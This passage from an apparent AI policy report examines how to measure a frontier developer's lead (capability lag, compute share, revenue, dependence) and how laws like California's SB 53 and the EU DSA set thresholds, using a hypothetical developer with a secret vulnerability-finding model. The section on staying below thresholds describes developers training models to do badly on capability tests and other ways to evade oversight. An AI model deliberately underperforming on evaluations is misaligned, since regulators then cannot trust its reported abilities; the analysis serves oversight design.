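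The lag also differs between domains. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, was six to seven months behind in October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Someone who used the overall three-month figure to plan defenses against hacking could expect open-weight models to catch up several months too early.

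Government testers don't entirely agree that open-weight models are furthest behind in cybersecurity. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and judged its overall ability similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, but its hacking ability similar to that of one from February 2026. That puts it six months behind overall but four in cybersecurity, whereas Epoch AI found the larger gap in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also matched GLM-5.2 to the February model, Claude Opus 4.6, on narrow cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives AISI's full range as four to seven months, down from six to ten. The disagreement may come from differences in the tests and their dates rather than in the models.

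A model can be well behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment with GLM-5.3, which was half a year behind closed models. It built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The experiment failed on Chrome.

### Models that the public can't use

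All of these figures rely mainly on models that outsiders can test. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since AISI began testing. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, anyone tracking only publicly available models would have noticed that capability about two months late.

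A developer that restricts access can give some users more capability than others. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while vetted organizations can apply for Mythos. A hacking test of Fable may therefore measure the safeguards as much as the model. Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis scores Fable 5 as customers receive it, including its fallbacks. This is the right approach for buyers, but the scores can understate what Anthropic's staff and vetted users can do.

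There is no reliable current estimate of how far internal models are ahead of public ones, but past releases give some idea. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and released it on April 16, 2025, nearly four months later. o3 scores 4.4 points higher on the ECI than o1, OpenAI's best model on sale that December, although the version of o3 released in April may have been better than the one announced. The delay was longer for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released in March 2023. Other delays are much shorter. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company gave that model to some organizations first but planned to offer it to all paying ChatGPT users within days.

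The longer delays are comparable to the leads that the public data show. If the leader holds its models back for h₁ months and its competitor for h₂ months, then

internal lead = public lead + h₁ − h₂.

Suppose two developers are tied in public, but the first releases its models after one month and the second after four. The second is then three months ahead internally. Either company could therefore have a substantial lead in a tie like the one in November 2026. The count of developers close to the frontier has the same weakness, as does the exclusive fraction, which misses any task that only a secret model can do. Outsiders can sometimes test a model early (Epoch AI's data include pre-release results for GPT-5.5), but they need the developer's permission, which Alder would have no reason to give.

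A restricted release can also make a lead less dangerous. AISI recommends that defenders use their access to closed models to prepare before open-weight models have the same abilities without safeguards. If selected companies use a model like Mythos Preview to repair their software, a two-month lead may reduce the harm that later models can do. An analyst should therefore record who has access as well as how long the lead is, because two months of access for the makers of hospital software is very different from two months for Alder alone.

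### Weaknesses in the tests

A test can't separate models that have reached its maximum score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. On a benchmark with the difficulty and slope of the original ARC-AGI, the ECI formula predicts scores of 99.3% for a model with an ECI of 169 and 99.8% for one with an ECI of 174, a difference that a few ambiguous questions could hide. WeirdML has a shallower slope and would still separate them, with predicted scores of 87% and 91%. The index can still rank the leading models as long as Epoch AI keeps adding harder tests, but their order then depends on a small number of recent ones. The 100% score on ExploitBench shows that the test was too easy to measure the full hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, and hacking is where a safety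 analyst most needs to know who is ahead.

Benchmarks can also contain errors. *Included benchmarks* explains how Epoch AI corrected for a 43% error rate in part of the first version of FrontierMath. With that many faulty questions, a perfect model could score only 57%, so the correction turns a raw score of 40% into 70%. In October, Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks from various sources. According to Mantell and Stewart, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

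Developers grading their own models is less of a problem for Epoch AI's index than for individual announcements. The index uses developers' own scores for 14 benchmarks, but most of these are old tests that current models pass easily, so they hardly affect the ranking of frontier models. Of the 14, Cybench, which tests hacking, is the most relevant to safety. The Remote Labor Index comparison deserves more caution because Anthropic published it at the launch of the model that scored highest.

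A more serious problem is that developers can train models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that open-weight models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Epoch AI also warns that its estimate may understate the gap for this reason. The larger gap on private benchmarks is a good reason to give them more weight, even though outsiders can't check them as easily.

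Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, shortens public leads. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai didn't respond. The claim about Opus 4.8 looks doubtful because Anthropic released that model only 19 days before GLM-5.2, which left very little time to collect its answers and train on them. GPT-5.5 had been available for nearly eight weeks.

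Even if distillation is common, it can't do much to limit a secret lead, because competitors can't copy a model's answers without access to them. The short lags between public models show how quickly others can catch up with a model they can use, so they shouldn't reassure anyone about Alder. A developer that keeps its best model to itself might stay ahead for longer, though competitors could still discover the same methods independently or hire its staff.

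### When a short lead matters

A lead of a few months matters little for most products, but it leaves ample time for a harmful act that takes a week, such as Alder's search of hospital software. Even the eight days between Fable 5.2 and the tie with GPT-6.2 Astra would be enough.

A short lead could also grow if the best model speeds up research on the next one. Let D₀ be the leader's advantage in points today. For each point of advantage, suppose the leader gains r extra points a year because its model does more of the research, while its competitor regains c points a year by copying or hiring. After t years,

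advantage = D₀ × e^((r − c)t).

After a year, a five-point advantage grows to 8.2 points if r exceeds c by 0.5 and shrinks to 3.0 if c exceeds r by 0.5. Keeping a model secret lowers c, so the most dangerous case is when AI helps greatly with research and the model isn't released. Nobody has measured r or c, but the pace of the frontier gives indirect evidence of whether AI is speeding up research at all.

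There is little sign of a growing speed-up in the record before June 2026. On Epoch AI's scores, the frontier rose by about 15 points a year from September 2024 to August 2025, and at almost exactly the same rate from then until Fable 5 came out. If AI had been doing a rapidly growing share of useful research, the pace should have increased. Hong's results also suggest that models can't yet replace skilled researchers. None of the six models tested in November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. But a model can make a researcher faster without replacing them, and Epoch AI's office tasks differ from building a language model.

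The later scores are the best evidence on the other side. The pace nearly doubled between June and November, and Fable 5.2 scored more than five points above what a pace of 14 points a year from Fable 5 would have predicted. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same, so an error in one model's score is a less likely explanation. *The Epoch Brief* also mentions OpenAI's soaring internal spending on AI coding, as Stewart reports, so at least one leading developer evidently thinks the help is worth paying for. The steady pace before June doesn't rule out a speed-up from AI either. If each new point is harder to gain than the last, researchers may have needed more and more help from AI just to maintain that pace.

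More computing power could also explain the jump. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $5.6 billion on compute in the second. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes using scores like these to detect a sudden acceleration, but scores alone can't identify its cause. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is a single data point. Five months of faster progress is too short to establish that AI is speeding up AI research, but long enough that the earlier steady trend offers little reassurance.

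If the pace does increase, leads in months and leads in points will give opposite impressions of the leader's advantage. At 56 points a year, four times the recent trend, the frontier would cover a five-point gap in about a month, so the leader's advantage would seem smaller than before. But a developer that stayed four months ahead would lead by 19 points, the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

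## Setting thresholds on the new measures

A lead of four months or 19 points has legal consequences only if a law sets them. To turn a measure into a rule, lawmakers have to choose a threshold and the period it applies to, require someone to report the figure, and give someone else the power to check it.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, reserves its strictest duties for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Search engines must publish their user numbers at least every six months, as Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains. The European Commission decides which services to designate for the strictest duties.

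Most requirements in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But none of the duties in the law's text requires a developer to disclose either number (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Each developer therefore determines for itself whether the law applies, and the state has to notice if the developer is wrong.

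### What the current triggers measure

| Law | Trigger | What it attaches to | Who reports the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations | One model | The developer notifies the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | One model | Nobody has to |
| California's SB 53 | Over $500 million in annual revenue | A developer and its affiliates | Nobody has to |
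| EU DSA | At least 45 million monthly users | One service | The provider, every six months |

Lawmakers use training compute as an early proxy for what a model can do, because a developer can estimate the compute before there is a model to test. New York and Illinois have adopted California's two thresholds. Training compute doesn't show how many copies of the model the developer can run, or whether other developers have better models.

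The $500 million revenue threshold is meant to spare small companies, but it measures a company's size rather than its AI business. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* points out that it counts revenue from every source, so a retailer that trained one large model would qualify. The threshold is also very low for the leading developers. At its average pace in the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in that much in less than six days.

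The user count measures reach, and ChatGPT's case shows that even a clear threshold can be slow to take effect. The average number of EU users of its search feature rose from 11.2 million to 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, just short of the threshold (Search Engine Land). By October 2025 it had passed the threshold and the Commission had begun an assessment (Euronews, 2025). The assessment was still under way in April 2026, when OpenAI published a figure of about 159 million (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). The Commission designated ChatGPT on August 31, making it the first AI chatbot in the top tier (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

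The extra duties, such as assessing risks to minors and elections, apply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. That is about 15 months after OpenAI first reported a number above the threshold. Doubt about whether the count exceeded the threshold can't have caused the delay, since the April figure was more than three times the threshold. The Commission presumably needed the time to decide whether a chatbot that only sometimes searches the web is a search engine. The count kept growing during that time, to 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

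OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million covers only people who use ChatGPT to search, who are "only a slice" of its EU users, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The figure is a count of users rather than a market share, and counts for different services overlap. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Bing, so the three counts add up to 642 million in a union of about 450 million people. The Commission must reset the threshold to 10% of the EU's population when that population changes enough (legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* quotes the rule). But the threshold does not depend on competitors' user numbers, so ChatGPT would have qualified with 159 million users however many Google had.

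None of the four triggers in the table uses a share of compute or a lead over competitors. The AI Act comes closest, because its compute threshold is a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But this definition doesn't require a lead, since a model tied with five others also meets it.

Two bills in Congress also rely on absolute amounts. The Great American AI Act would reuse the $500 million revenue threshold, according to ArcaMax. The July text of the FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan's office, *The Frontier Act*, 2026) places duties on any "very large frontier developer". It also defines "AI-related development expenditures", which include spending on training and evaluation. These terms suggest that spending helps determine which developers qualify as very large.

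### Staying below the line

Any fixed threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. The simplest way to stay below a training-compute threshold is to split the training. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the original run's total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by stopping at 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and resuming the next month. But a developer could train three specialized models with 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations each, for coding, biology and planning, and write a program that passes tasks between them. Together they would take 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train, but none would be a frontier model under the law.

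Distillation is another way around the threshold, because it takes much less training. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes how New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from frontier models. The amended act's definition refers only to training compute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A regulator could look for models clustered just below the threshold, or for models that score much higher than expected for their training compute.

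Renting chips or using a data center abroad doesn't change how many operations a training run takes, but the electricity bills and purchase records that serve as evidence then belong to another company, possibly in another country. New York's law excludes companies that only host models. A threshold based on compute ownership would be much easier to escape than one based on training operations, because a developer that leases all its compute has an ownership share of zero.

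Spending can reveal computing capacity that a developer hasn't reported. Suppose a developer reports using 200,000 chips but pays cloud companies $10 billion a year. At about $2 per chip-hour, renting one chip all year costs about $17,500, so the payments would cover about 570,000 chips. The developer would have to explain the other 370,000.

A capability threshold is probably the easiest to game, because the developer usually runs the tests. The developer can give the model less time per question, test only the version with safeguards, or train the model to do badly. Warning signs include a new model that took several times as much compute as the last one but scores no higher, and a model that does much better in the developer's own work than in the reported tests. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in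 good faith. It is less clear that the ban applies to a developer that never runs the most revealing test.

Growth in computing power can make a threshold obsolete even if no developer tries to avoid it. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated 16-bit speed. If training achieves 40% of that, reaching a threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. OpenAI's research computers at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 870,000 H100s, could have done that in just over three days if all of them had been used to train one model. By 2030, few of the models above the threshold will be at the frontier. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models above it will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

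Better methods also let capable models fall below a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take an eighth of that in two years. The threshold will then cover hundreds of models that are no longer exceptional, while missing new ones as capable as those that originally worried lawmakers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) gave the same warning about efficiency and distillation, but still supported thresholds because they keep rules narrow and proportionate.

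How quickly an outdated threshold can be fixed depends on who may change it. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust which developers it covered. The legislature removed that power and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The state's technology department will instead recommend changes each year, starting by January 1, 2027, and these will take effect only if the legislature enacts them. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the Act's compute threshold without a new law.

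### Absolute and relative thresholds

California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the state's Department of Technology to consider how early a developer can know that a definition covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. An absolute threshold does well on the first two criteria. For example, a developer planning a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations knows before it starts that it will cross California's threshold.

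Relative thresholds do badly on all three. A developer can't calculate its share of the world's compute without knowing how much everyone else has, and its capability lead may disappear when a competitor releases a better model. Relative thresholds can also create odd incentives. A leader could escape a rule based on its lead by giving its methods to the second-placed developer. That would reduce the leader's power to act alone but might put a dangerous capability in more hands.

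Whether an absolute or a relative threshold is better depends on the harm. Suppose ten developers each have 10% of the compute and a model that can design a lethal virus. A rule that applies only above a 15% share would exclude all ten, although each could cause a disaster, while an absolute capability threshold would cover them. But if the concern is that only one developer can find flaws in hospital software, an absolute threshold may not single that developer out. Regulators can combine the two by using an absolute threshold to determine who has to report and a relative one to determine which of those developers get closer scrutiny.

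Where to set the number depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a probability p that a developer is dangerous. A false alarm costs F, and a correct alarm prevents harm worth M. Raising the alarm is worthwhile if

p > F/(F + M).

If the alarm only requires a report that costs the developer $1 million, and the report would prevent $1 billion of harm, the regulator should raise the alarm whenever p is above about 0.1%. If the alarm instead halts a training run at a cost of $500 million, p must exceed 33%. A law should therefore set low thresholds for cheap duties and high ones for expensive duties. M should include only the harm that the alarm would prevent. If a report has a one-in-ten chance of averting a $1 billion disaster, M is $100 million and the cutoff for p rises to about 1%.

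Imposing heavy duties above a single threshold and none below it is a mistake, partly because it gives a company with $499 million in revenue a strong reason not to grow past a $500 million threshold. California reduces this problem by applying some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, to smaller developers that train frontier models.

### Alder through every measure

The measures give different results for Alder, the hypothetical developer with a secret model that finds software flaws. Suppose the market for models is worth $60 billion a year and Alder has $1.8 billion of it, or 3%. Alder rents chips equivalent to a million H100s, about 6% of the 16 million running worldwide at the end of 2025, and uses most of them for research. Its public model is six months behind the frontier, but its secret model is 10 points ahead of every other developer's best model on the Epoch Capabilities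 Index. If the frontier advances 14 points a year, that is a lead of 8.6 months.

For the dependence measure, suppose Alder's models sort 2% of hospitals' emergency calls, and 5% of that work couldn't move to another model within an hour. If Alder failed, 0.1% of all emergency calls would still have no model to sort them after an hour.

The table also shows Alder after each of two changes. In one, it stops selling models. In the other, it sells the strong model, wins 40% of the market and rents more chips. It then handles 40% of the emergency calls, a quarter of which couldn't be moved within an hour. The cutoffs are only illustrative.

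| Measure and cutoff | Keeps the strong model secret | Stops selling anything | Sells the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue share, 30% | 3% | 0% | 40%, alarm |
| Contribution to the HHI, 900 points | 9 | 0 | 1,600, alarm |
| Compute share by use, 10% | 6% | 6% | 12%, alarm |
| Capability lead in public models, 3 months | None | None | 8.6 months, alarm |
| Capability lead including secret models, 3 months | 8.6 months, alarm | 8.6 months, alarm | 8.6 months, alarm |
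| Emergency calls stranded after an hour, 5% | 0.1% | 0% | 10%, alarm |

While Alder keeps the model to itself, only the capability lead that counts secret models raises an alarm, and outsiders can't see that number. When Alder sells the model, all six measures raise an alarm, although the makers of hospital software can now use the model to fix flaws in their software. The new alarms are still useful because Alder has gained market power, and its failure would strand many patients. But a regulator that relied on them would start looking after the best time to prevent a secret attack had passed. The HHI contribution adds no information here because, for a single firm, it is the revenue share squared.

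Lowering the compute cutoff to 5% would flag Alder in every column. On the estimates for the end of 2025, it would also flag OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, but not SpaceXAI, at 3.8%. Flagging four extra developers would do little harm if the only consequence were a confidential report on internal models, but much more if developers had to stop training.

Existing law does better than the market measures in the first column. If Alder trained its secret model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, it is a large frontier developer under California law. It must publish a safety framework and give the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

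The second column shows a gap in the duty to send those summaries. The duty applies only to large frontier developers, and revenue determines which developers count as large. If Alder stops selling at the end of 2026 and has no wealthy parent company, its 2026 revenue keeps it covered through 2027. In January 2028 it drops out, even if it is still running the most dangerous model in the world. It would still have to report serious incidents, but it would no longer have to send the regular summaries.

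New York's original law depended partly on whether the compute for a model cost more than $100 million, so a developer with no customers could still be covered. The 2026 amendment replaced the compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue line, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A test based on development spending would keep Alder covered in all three columns, because running a million chips costs money. It would still exempt small companies, which is the main reason for having a revenue line.

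### What a regulator could compel

To measure revenue share, a regulator needs audited accounts and a definition of the market, and competition authorities can already order firms to hand over sales data. Measuring dependence requires information from customers, such as which model a hospital uses and how long it would take to switch. The state AI laws regulate developers, so a health or energy regulator would be better placed to ask customers for this information. A regulator could start with the few services whose failure would endanger lives.

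To set a threshold on compute, a regulator would need to know how many chips each developer uses, where they are, how the developer divides them between research and customers, and when the chips' owners can take them back. From January 2027, New York will require large frontier developers to file a statement naming certain owners and contacts, so the state will at least know whom to ask. Its financial regulator will publish a list of the developers that have filed. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the statement doesn't mention chips or training compute, but the regulator has broad power to make rules under the act and may be able to add them.

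Information about what secret models can do is the hardest to get. California requires developers to provide summaries of their own assessments, by default every three months, but doesn't require them to let officials test the models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the state needs stronger ways to evaluate models, and leaves open which companies to cover. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission more power, including the right to request documents and to evaluate a model itself. But the act mainly covers models that developers place on the EU market, so a model that Alder uses only for its own research would probably fall outside it.

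Even with full access to Alder, a regulator couldn't calculate its compute share or its lead without information about other developers and chip owners. California can demand records from developers that do business there, but it can't inspect a Chinese developer's unreleased model or count a foreign government's chips. Missing chips make Alder's compute share look too large, and a missing rival model makes its lead look too long. Both errors produce false alarms rather than misses, as long as the regulator has tested Alder's own best model. A rough relative threshold is therefore good enough for deciding whom to inspect, but too uncertain to justify stopping a developer's work.
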